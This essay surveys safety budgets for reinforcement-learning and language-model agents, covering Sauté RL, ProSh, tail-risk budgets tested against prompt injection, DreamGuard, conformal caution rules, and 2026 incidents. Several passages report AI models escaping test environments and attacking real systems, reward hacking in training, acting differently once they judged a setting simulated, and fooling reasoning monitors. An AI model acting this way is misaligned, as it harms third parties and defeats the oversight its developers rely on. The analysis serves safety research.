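Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, deal with dead ends directly. Their agent first learns the lowest future cost it can expect from each state, V(s), and the lowest it can expect if it starts with a particular action, Q(s,a). With a remaining budget of δ, it may take only actions for which Q(s,a) is at most δ. They prove that when nothing is random and each cost is simply subtracted from the budget, a policy stays within the budget if and only if it obeys this rule.

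Chance makes plain subtraction fail. Suppose the robot has 3 units left and considers an action that costs nothing now. With equal chance, it leads either to an empty street where the robot needs no further budget or to a crowded one where it must expect to spend at least 4. The expected cost is 2, so the action passes. But in the crowded street, 3 units are not enough. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update, which without discounting is:

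$$\delta' = V(s') + \delta - Q(s,a)$$

In the example, the new budget is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 in the crowded street and 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 in the empty one. The robot can always continue, and the average is still 3. As in Haviv's example, bad luck raises the limit and good luck lowers it, so the robot in the empty street has less freedom because it might have entered the crowded one.

It is not obvious from the formula what uses up this budget. Consider the slack, meaning the part of the budget beyond the least that the agent needs. Rearranging the formula gives:

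$$\delta' - V(s') = \left[\delta - V(s)\right] - \left[Q(s,a) - V(s)\right]$$

The last bracket is the extra harm expected from the chosen action compared with the safest one. The agent's slack shrinks when it takes an unnecessary risk, even if no harm results, but stays the same when it chooses the safest action, even if harm does result. The budget therefore tracks avoidable risk, unlike a counter that subtracts each harm as it occurs.

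Brahmanage and Kumar trained their agents only on recorded data and tested them on 38 standard simulated tasks. Average measured harm was below the limit on all 38, and on 16 of them their method earned the most reward of any method that met the limit. Some individual runs must still have gone well over the limit, because on one task the average was 0.79 of the limit with a standard deviation of 2.1.

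They also trained an agent to steer ships through the Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded voyages. In the most crowded fifth of situations, human captains came within 555 metres of another vessel in 30% of cases, and the agent did so in 26%. The agent reached its destination 88% of the time. One rival method cut close encounters to 11% but never reached its destination.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) updates the budget in a similar way but gives the agent more freedom in dividing it. It starts from a small problem in which the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and earns an average reward of 0.5. Sauté RL cannot find this policy because one of the policy's possible runs costs more than 0.5. In ProSh, the agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and the average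 of these budgets must not exceed the agent's remaining budget.

If a proposal's expected harm exceeds the remaining budget, a shield mixes in the safest known action. Suppose the agent has a budget of 3, its proposal has an expected harm of 5, and the safest action has an expected harm of 1. The shield follows the proposal half the time and takes the safest action the other half, which lowers the expected harm to 3. If even the safest action would exceed the budget, the agent takes it anyway. This handles an exceeded budget better than Sauté RL's flat penalty does, because the agent still tries to minimize further harm.

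The shield has to estimate costs, and errors in its estimates can add up. In the conference version of the paper, also called *ProSh*, Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) prove that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error in the estimates and γ is the discount factor for costs. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20 units, so the expected cost in the driving tasks could be twice the budget. In their experiments, a version of Sauté RL was the only other method about as safe as ProSh during training, and it earned less reward.

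The two-junction example shows how these methods differ. The robot starts with 3 units again:

| Limit | What the robot does | Average points | Chance of spending more than 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit, with a counter | Shortcut, then a second shortcut if 2 units are left | 9 | 0% |
| Hard limit, without a counter | One shortcut and one detour | 8 | 0% |
| Remaining budget divided by junctions left | Detour, then shortcut | 8 | 0% |
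| Limit on expected cost, as in ProSh | Two shortcuts | 10 | 25% |

Dividing the budget evenly allows 1.5 units at the first junction, too little for a shortcut that may use 2. A limit on the expected total allows both shortcuts, since each uses 1.5 units on average, and the robot takes the second even if the first used 2. The robot earns the most under this limit, but in a quarter of runs both shortcuts use 2 units, for a total of 4. These newer methods handle bad luck better than Sauté RL partly because their guarantees about any single run are weaker.

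### Refills and permanent losses

Sauté RL resets the counter to its full value at the start of every episode, so neither harm nor restraint in one episode affects what the agent may do in the next. Within an episode, the agent isn't penalized for harm until the budget is gone. It gets no extra reward for finishing with 30 units left rather than 1, which probably explains why the double-pendulum agents used about 95% of their budgets.

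This causes few problems in a simulator, but outside one the limit's effect depends on how long an episode lasts and who can start a new one. A robot with a budget of 3 units a day can use up to 1,095 units a year. If restarting the robot also refills its budget, an operator who restarts it after every failure effectively removes the limit.

Simmer, the training method in the companion paper by Sootla and colleagues, carries information from one stage of training to the next. The agent starts with a strict budget, which grows towards the final one during training. In the harder driving tasks it went from 10 to 25 units in steps of 5. In two more flexible versions, the budget rises when the agent has recently done little harm and falls when it has done a lot. On the pendulum task this reduced the number of runs that broke the limit, except for a burst of violations at the beginning. Sootla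 and colleagues regard that burst as unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment has to do some harm to learn what is harmful.

Learning in this way is unacceptable if one unit of cost represents something that can't be restored. For the database agent, there is no hard budget on realised losses between zero and one. A budget of zero rules out every job, because every job might cause a loss, and a budget of one does nothing to prevent the first loss.

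A middle course is to give the agent a budget for risk instead of harm, like the earlier budget of 10%. Sauté RL could enforce such a budget without modification, since the amounts it deducts can be any nonnegative numbers. But its guarantee would then cover only the total risk, so the agent could still destroy records.

A single counter also makes every kind of harm interchangeable. If a near miss and a permanent loss both use 1 unit, a budget of 20 permits 20 permanent losses. The obvious solution is a separate budget for permanent losses. Sauté RL does not cover several budgets at once, but Brahmanage and Kumar allow a separate counter for each kind of harm. Under hard limits, though, adding a second budget makes McMahan and Zhu's problem so hard that no efficient method is known for finding even one acceptable policy.

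## Language-model agents: risk budgets within a task and restrictions after an incident

In a simulator, the designer decides in advance how much of the safety budget each action uses. An agent built on a large language model, such as the coding agents that deleted the Replit and PocketOS databases, has no such predefined values. It reads a request, makes a plan, and calls tools such as a search engine, an email program or a database. To give it a safety budget, someone has to assign a number to the danger of each call before it runs.

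### A budget for one task

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gets this number from a set of rules and a second language model. The rules check the tool's name and inputs for signs of risk. Words like "search" and "read" suggest a safe call, while "delete", "send" and "payment" suggest a dangerous one, as do passwords, personal data and addresses outside the company. The rules assign each call to one of four risk levels, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 units, and multiply this figure by 0.8 if the call only reads something, 1.8 if it sends something, and 2.2 if it does something irreversible. Outside recipients and personal data raise it further. The second model then rates the same call in context, and the system combines the two scores.

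A task starts with a safety budget of 20 units, and the cost of each completed step comes off it. Before a step, the system draws 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, scores each one, sorts them from cheapest to most expensive, and averages roughly the top 5%:

$$\hat M = \sum_{k=190}^{200} w_k\, c_{(k)}$$

Here c₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest of the 200 costs. The weights w add up to 1 and rise slightly towards the highest-cost output. The result is the tail risk, a measure of how bad the step could be in its worst few outcomes. If 195 of the outputs have a cost of 1 unit and five have a cost of 30, the plain average is about 1.7 units, but the tail risk is about 14.

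The system compares the tail risk with the remaining budget:

- If the tail risk is lower, the step goes ahead.
- If the two are equal, the step goes ahead and the task ends there.
- If the tail risk is higher, the system rejects the step, returns to the state before it, rules that action out and asks the agent for another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and stops.

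The check comes before the action, so it can prevent the first permanent loss, which a budget of one realised loss cannot do. But it does not add up the agent's risks, because the system tests each step by its tail risk and then deducts only the units for the output the agent actually produced. In the example above, the action passes while at least 14.4 units remain, and it usually uses 1 unit. An agent could therefore take it six times in a row, with a 14% chance of at least one 30-unit outcome. The running total in the database example, which adds 2% per job, would have counted the risk of all six actions regardless of their outcomes.

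The rules also produce some odd results if they alone determine how many units each action uses. Deleting a file uses 13.2 units (6 × 2.2), so a new budget allows one deletion but not two. Looking something up uses 0.4. After seventeen lookups the agent has exactly 13.2 units left and can still delete a file, but after eighteen it cannot, although the lookups harmed nobody. Fifty lookups use up the whole budget. An email to an outside address uses at least 38.9 units, so the agent could never write to a customer. The second model's score would change these figures, but as long as harmless steps use any units, long tasks will be harder to finish than short ones.

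The check covers only the next step, like the filter that lets a robot drive into a street with no low-risk way out. This matters less for software, because an agent that uses up its risk budget can usually stop, although stopping halfway through moving a database could still do damage.

### Results under attack

Pan and colleagues tested the system mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. A direct attack puts them in the user's request, and an indirect one hides them in material that a tool returns. On a benchmark called Agent Security Bench, these percentages of attacks succeeded:

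| Model running the agent | Direct, no defence | Direct, with budget | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75 | 43.50 | 45.50 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50 | 48.35 | 23.75 | 17.05 |
| GPT-4o | 55.50 | 40.35 | 62.00 | 45.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80 | 48.40 | 63.15 | 42.25 |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with the defence (63.6% on average) as with no defence (61.8%). But on each of these models, at least 40% of direct attacks still succeeded. Pan and colleagues report average improvements of 48% for direct attacks and 70% for indirect ones, but the average attack success rates in their results fall by only 41% and 39%.

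To find out which parts of the system matter, they removed them one at a time. These are the success rates of direct attacks:

| Version | Llama3-70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.50 | 48.40 |
| Without the model of how risk carries over between steps | 50.75 | 53.75 |
| Without extra weight on the worst outputs | 50.50 | 63.00 |
| One sampled output instead of 200 | 66.25 | 72.35 |
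| Plain average instead of tail risk | 69.75 | 77.75 |
| Without the budget | 87.75 | 81.25 |
| No defence at all | 87.75 | 69.80 |

Removing the budget weakens the defense most. It returns Llama3-70B to exactly its undefended rates, 87.75% for direct attacks and 45.50% for indirect ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that the shared budget is critical for controlling risk across steps, but this test cannot show that. Removing the budget removes every limit, so the scores never lead to a refusal and can't stop an attack. Testing the conclusion would require a version that keeps the same scores and tail risk but caps each step at 20 units, without deducting what earlier steps used. The ablations do not include one.

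The version without a model of how risk carries over comes closest to testing the effect of tracking earlier costs. If that version also ignores earlier costs, tracking them lowers the success of direct attacks by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The evidence for the scoring is clearer, since Llama3-70B does 26 points worse when a plain average replaces the tail risk.

Removing the extra weight on the worst outputs raises the success rate on GPT-5.2 by almost 15 points. This result looks wrong, because the worst output in the tail counts only about 5% more than the least bad one. Either the version without the weighting differed from the full system in some other way, or the measurements are noisier than they look.

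### Guards that check each step separately

Most earlier safeguards of this kind check each action separately. GuardAgent, for example, is a second agent that decides whether what the first one is doing is safe. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, Pan and colleagues compared such guards with their own system, using GPT-4o:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 56.7% |
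| AgentSentinel | 5.0% | 10.2% |
| GuardAgent | 5.0% | 34.9% |
| Tail-risk budget | 3.9% | 63.3% |

The guards stop nearly as many attacks as the budget does, but agents get far less work done under them. This is an advantage for the budget system, though it could come from better scoring as easily as from the shared total. Pan and colleagues also report "false positive" rates of 36.7% for their system and 65.1% for GuardAgent. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks that the agent failed to complete, so they don't measure how often a defence wrongly flags harmless cases. Even the agent with no defence has a rate of 43.3%, although nothing was flagging its actions.

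There is still a good reason to look at more than one step. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to that folder. Each step looks routine, but together they publish a confidential document. A remaining risk budget would help only if the first two steps had used much of it, because the budget tracks the amount of earlier risk but not the kind.

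DreamGuard keeps a learned summary of the task so far and uses it to estimate two things before each action: whether this action would do harm immediately, and whether the task is heading towards harm. It smooths the second estimate over time:

$$\bar p_t = \beta\,\bar p_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,p_t$$

Here p is the latest estimate and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long earlier estimates count. DreamGuard combines this average with the most recent estimates and the risk of immediate harm, then allows, holds or blocks the action. In tests on dangerous long tasks, it stepped in before the first harmful action 96.3% of the time.

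Unlike a spent budget, this evidence fades. If β is 0.9, an early warning keeps only 12% of its weight after twenty more steps. Fifty harmless lookups would not stop the agent, but a patient attacker may be able to spread an attack out until the early signs no longer count. Fading is reasonable for evidence that goes out of date, but not for a guarantee about total harm, since deleted records stay deleted however many safe steps follow.

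### What companies restricted in 2026

All of these limits reset with the next task. When an agent causes serious harm, its developer has to decide what it may do in later tasks, as Anthropic and OpenAI both had to in 2026.

Anthropic reported in July that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises against fictional targets. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models. Anthropic first treated them mainly as operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that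 favoured carrying on.

OpenAI's most serious incident also came in July, when models under test left their isolated environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes its safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a model in training gained limited internet access in September. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

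Other company statements from the summer describe further pauses: Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The main restrictions were:

| Company | What it stopped | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Added software that blocks escape attempts, isolated risky tests better, and set rules for outside testers |
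| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Added similar software; some environments stayed closed until staff could review them |
| OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Built tests from its failures, improved its training, added monitoring and replayed past cases |
| OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Strengthened research environments and extended monitoring |
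| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Investigated the September incident and added two independent barriers |

None of these restrictions works like a safety budget. Neither company announced how many incidents it would accept, and a month without incidents did not by itself restore permissions. The pauses ended after repairs and new tests. Some changes have no end date. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) reported in October that OpenAI no longer lets its most advanced models reach the internet during training. That rule also applies to future models that have caused no incidents.

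According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the incident, as reasons for its August pause. OpenAI had judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. This rule is forward-looking, because it would have applied even if no incident had occurred. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent.

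OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. Permission would then depend on positive evidence of safety, even for an agent with no known incidents.

These accounts come from the companies, which also decided when they had done enough to restart. Anthropic has hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents independently.

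### How much one failure shows

If past harm matters only as evidence, its weight depends on what people already knew. Take the database agent again, but suppose that its owners don't know how often it destroys records. Their best estimate is m, and the evidence behind it is worth as much as N earlier jobs. If the agent then causes k losses in n more jobs, a standard Bayesian calculation (with a beta distribution for the unknown rate) gives

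$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{mN + k}{N + n}$$

Suppose three owners each estimate the chance of a loss at 0.1% per job, and the next job destroys some records:

| Evidence behind the first estimate | Estimate after one loss | Jobs without a loss needed to return to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 100 jobs | 1.09% | 999 |
| Worth 1,000 jobs | 0.20% | 999 |
| Worth 10,000 jobs | 0.11% | 999 |

The same loss multiplies the first owner's estimate by eleven and barely changes the third's. With a cap of 0.5% risk per job, only the first owner would stop the agent. The harm is equal in all three cases, but the first owner learns much more from it.

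The last column is the same in every row. If an agent's estimated loss rate is 1 in 1,000, a single loss raises the estimate, and it takes 999 further jobs without a loss to bring it back down, however strong the earlier evidence was. A suspended agent does no jobs, so its estimate can't recover that way. The new evidence has to come from tests, which is why OpenAI replayed past cases before it restored access to its long-running model.

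Tests are weaker evidence than real work if the agent can tell the difference. Anthropic built a simulated version of its most serious incident and ran newer models in it. The models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

The estimate also depends on which jobs it includes. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but in Anthropic's simulation of the original incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The first rate is probably so low because few runs combined a live connection with an exercise that had no proper solution. An owner deciding about the next job needs the rate for similar jobs.

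Counting only realised harm also ignores useful evidence. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the same transcript, and in most reruns it continued the attack. This suggests that the model stopped by luck, which a record of realised harm would not show. OpenAI's policy avoids part of this problem because the company investigates safeguard failures whether or not harm follows, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

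### Copies, retrained models and new versions

A human worker's record stays with one person, but a developer can run a thousand copies of a model at once, retrain it overnight, or replace it with a new version under a similar name.

Exact copies are the simplest case. They have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a failure by one copy is evidence about all of them. In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, four separate runs of one exercise attacked the same real target. The first attack should count against the other three runs as well, but the formula should not treat the four attacks as independent failures, because the runs shared a model, a task and a misconfiguration.

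Budgets need to be pooled across copies for a different reason. If a thousand copies each have a budget of 20 units, their budgets total 20,000, and an owner who promised a total of 20 could break that promise long before any copy reached its own limit.

Even an exact copy of a model may be safer under different conditions. Anthropic's models ran these exercises without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released products. The company found that the safeguards on one of those products, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A record that names only the model would omit the conditions that made the harm possible.

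A model's record is partial evidence about how newer versions will behave. In the simulated incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Giving the newer models a clean record would have greatly understated their risk, and assuming they were as dangerous as Mythos 5 would have overstated it.

The formula can handle this if the developer gives the old record less weight. Suppose the developer gives the old failure rate of 80% the weight of only five tests of the new version. After fifty tests with fifteen failures, the estimate is (4 + 15)/55, or about 35%, and the old record hardly matters. For rare harms, though, the predecessor's record may remain the best evidence for a long time. If the old version destroyed records on 0.2% of jobs, and the developer gives that rate the weight of 1,000 jobs, fifty tests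 without a loss lower the estimate only to 0.19%.

Retraining can also remove a fault while leaving its cause in place. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and went back to a version saved before the model had learned this. The model could have learned the same habit again from the same training tasks, so Anthropic changed them too. During a later review, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for various problems and reinstated them only after repairs.

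When an owner has promised to limit total losses, by contrast, past losses still count after the model is replaced. Suppose the database agent's owner has promised clients at most one loss a year. The agent causes one in March, and in April the developer replaces it with a much safer model. The evidence about the old model now matters less, but the clients have still lost their records. The owner is still bound by the promise, which allows no more losses that year, even with the new model.

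For now, developers keep most of these records themselves. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process in which any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company publishes straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them, but the company still makes the final decision, and it has some of the same reasons not to disclose an incident as a driver has not to report a minor accident.

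An honest company can also miss incidents. Anthropic overlooked its fourth incident in its first search and found it only while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But monitoring can still miss serious incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that nothing around it was real.

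## Limits that tighten after harm and loosen after good behaviour

After the incidents of 2026, people at Anthropic and OpenAI decided when to restore a restricted model's permissions. Some algorithms make this kind of decision automatically at every step. They tighten an agent's limits after harm and loosen them after a period without harm. The agent therefore earns credit for restraint, and the algorithms' equations show how much credit it can build up.

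### Safe choices that pay for experiments

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose. The agent can find the best arm only by trying some that may be bad. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

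The company knows that its present design, the default, earns μ₀ per round on average. If α is the share it can afford to lose, then after every round t its choices must satisfy:

$$\mu(a_1) + \mu(a_2) + \dots + \mu(a_t) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t$$

Here μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, and a with a number is the arm chosen in the round with that number. The budget is the left side minus the right side. It measures reward instead of harm, and the agent can add to it.

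Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. The rule requires 0.45 per round, so each round of the default adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial that earns nothing takes away 0.45, so nine default rounds build enough budget for one such trial. After those ten rounds, the company has earned 4.5, exactly 90% of the 5 that the default would have earned. A trial that earns 0.4 takes away only 0.05, so one default round is enough. A design that earns 0.6 adds 0.15 to the budget, three times as much as the default does, so an agent that finds a better design can use it to build budget for further experiments.

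The agent doesn't know the average rewards of the new designs, so it has to estimate its budget. Conservative UCB, the algorithm Wu and colleagues propose, first picks the arm with the highest plausible average reward. It then calculates what the budget would be if this arm, and every new arm it has already tried, were as bad as the evidence allows. If the result is negative, it plays the default instead. In the example, it plays the default nine times and runs its first experiment in round ten. It counts early trials as having zero reward, even if their actual rewards were high, because a few observations can't rule out an average of zero. As evidence comes in, the algorithm revalues its past trials, so the budget can grow even without more plays of the default.

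Caution slows learning. Researchers measure this as regret, the reward an agent misses by not always choosing the best arm. Wu and colleagues compare their algorithm, Conservative UCB, with a simpler one that plays only the default until it has built up enough margin to cover the most that ordinary learning could lose. In the worst case, the simpler algorithm multiplies the regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB only adds an amount that is proportional to 1/(αμ₀) and grows very slowly with the number of rounds. No algorithm can avoid adding roughly that much regret.

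The rule has to hold after every round, and this matters in practice. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes an algorithm that checks its budget only at fixed checkpoints, and in the experiments the budget fell below zero between checkpoints.

Even the stricter rule permits a long bad stretch. If Zonlex plays the default for 900 days, it builds up enough budget for 100 days in a row with no revenue. Conservative UCB tends to use up its budget as it goes, but the rule doesn't require that. Zonlex's survival through those 100 days depends on whether it saved the money it earned earlier. Credit for restraint makes sense here because money earned in one month can pay the bills in another.

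### When the default no longer restores the budget

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, a bad round can leave the agent in a worse state for the next one. A shop that experiments with its orders may fill its warehouse with goods nobody wants, and returning to the old ordering rule won't bring back the old profits immediately. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that playing safe may therefore fail to rebuild the budget, so an agent has to be more careful about experimenting.

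They compare the default with the rewards the agent could expect from the policies it has followed so far, rather than with its actual rewards, because even the best possible policy can fall behind the default through bad luck. Their algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of what each of those policies earned, with a deduction for the state in which the policy may have had to start. It tries a new policy only if the total would stay high enough for as long as that policy might run.

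In a simulated stock-control problem, the default policy earned 0.565 per step and the best policy earned 0.603. The algorithm never broke the rule, but the same learner without that constraint often did in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when the tolerated loss was small.

The proof assumes that the agent will eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough, but some assumption about recovery is needed if safe behaviour is to make up for past losses, because a bankrupt shop, for example, can't earn back its losses by ordering sensibly.

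### Adjusting caution after every step

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, dispense with the known default reward. Their method adjusts a single number, λ, that sets how cautious the agent is. With higher values meaning more caution (they write it the other way round), the rule is:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The loss ℓ is the harm done at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm that the designer will accept, and η sets how strongly the agent reacts. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a step with the maximum harm of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A step without harm lowers λ by 0.005, so the extra caution takes nineteen harmless steps to wear off.

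The arithmetic is the same as for the owners who needed 999 clean jobs to offset one loss, but λ is not an estimate of risk. It rises by 0.095 after every full unit of harm, however long the agent's record is. Unlike a risk estimate, it can also fall below zero, and it can keep falling for as long as nothing goes wrong.

Adding up all the updates shows what λ measures:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_1 + \eta\left[(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t) - \alpha t\right]$$

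The bracket is the total harm so far minus an allowance of α per step. The rule therefore works as a safety budget that refills a little at every step, and the agent becomes more cautious as the remaining budget falls. Unlike DreamGuard's running average, the rule gives an old harm the same weight as a recent one. A harm's effect wears off only because the total allowance keeps growing.

The method's guarantee limits the average harm after t steps:

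$$\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_t}{t} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_1)/\eta + K}{t}$$

The result holds if the agent is "eventually safe", meaning there is some level of caution, λ_safe, such that whenever λ stays at or above it for K steps, the average harm over those steps is at most α. K can be larger than 1 because a robot may need a few steps to change course. The proof also requires λ to start no more than η above λ_safe.

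This works because once λ has been above λ_safe for K steps, average harm is at or below the target, so λ stops rising. λ measures how far total harm exceeds the allowance, so that excess can't keep growing either. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. But it does require some level of caution that keeps average harm at or below the target, and no such level exists for a robot in a street where every way out does too much harm.

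Suppose λ starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and K is 1. With the earlier values of α and η, the excess is at most 11 units, so the agent may do up to 16 units of harm in 100 steps, 61 in 1,000 and 511 in 10,000. The average approaches 5% over long runs, but it can be as high as 16% over 100 steps.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy area in drone footage of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person:

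| Planner | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes | 8.6 s |
| Adjusts caution, η = 50 | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes | 20.0 s |
| Adjusts caution, η = 100 | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No | 17.4 s |
| Adjusts caution, η = 1,000 | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No | 16.2 s |
| Always very cautious | 6.29 m | 2.27 m | No | Never arrived |

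The values of η are large because the loss is in metres. All five planners met the target, including the two that hit somebody. The planner that ignored people had a higher average distance than those that adjusted their caution. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the collision at η = 50 to the robot's slow reaction to people nearby, and stronger reactions did prevent collisions in this scene. However, the guarantee covers only the average, so a designer can't use it to choose a value of η that will prevent collisions in the next scene.

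### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same rule to control language-model agents. In their system, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a main model gives each available action a score U for usefulness. Several weaker models, the overseers, also score each action, and the system compares their scores with the ones they give to a cautious fallback action, such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ is the sum of these differences, an idea adapted from attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

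$$U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$$

Suppose an action scores 8 for usefulness, the fallback scores 5, and the differences between the overseers' scores for the two actions add up to 6. The agent switches to the fallback once λ reaches (8 − 5)/6 = 0.5. If the overseers score the two actions almost the same, and the differences add up to only 0.6, λ has to reach 5, and the agent may do a lot of harm before then. Overman and Bayati prove that their system is eventually safe if the fallback is harmless, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the fallback.

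They tested it on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The fallback was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. These are the averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

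| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The agents exceeded the 5% target by about one violation per run, well within what the guarantee allows after 100 steps. Compared with having no limit, the 15% target did not reduce the agent's reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone* but reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*.

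Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, so any kind of harm it overlooked would have counted as good behaviour. Overman and Bayati show that if the measured loss is always too low by some amount, the true average loss can exceed the target by that amount indefinitely. An agent that hid half its harms could cause harm on 10% of steps under a 5% target. Late reports of harm matter much less, because a delay of up to 20 steps adds at most 20 units to the guaranteed limit on total harm.

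### How much credit a clean record earns

Suppose an agent starts at λ_safe, which is again 1, and has no chance to do harm for a long time. After that, every step offers a harmful action that it will take whenever λ is below 1. This table shows how many times in a row it does harm before it becomes cautious again, with α at 0.05 and η at 0.1:

| Clean steps beforehand | Harmful steps in a row | Harmful steps in a row if λ can't go below 0 |
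|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 527 | 11 |

After 10,000 harmless steps, the agent can do harm on 527 steps in a row while its average harm rate stays no higher than about 5%. Overman and Bayati use a similar construction to prove that their guarantee can't be much improved. In their construction, λ starts far below the safe level, and every step may be harmful until λ rises to that level.

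The agent in this example earned its credit without showing restraint, because it had no harmful action to turn down. The rule gives the same credit whether the agent turned down a harmful action or never had one available. For the database agent, a month of routine lookups would lower caution as much as a month of carefully handled deletions, although the lookups give little evidence of how it handles deletions.

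Without a minimum, the rule can also push λ below zero. The penalty then becomes a bonus, and the agent prefers actions that its overseers score differently from the fallback. A minimum of zero prevents this, and Overman and Bayati use one in another of their experiments. It also caps the credit, as the last column shows. The limit on average harm still holds, because the minimum can only make λ higher than it would be under the original rule. A designer can therefore keep average harm within the limit without offering unlimited credit, though an agent with capped credit may do less useful work than the limit would have allowed.

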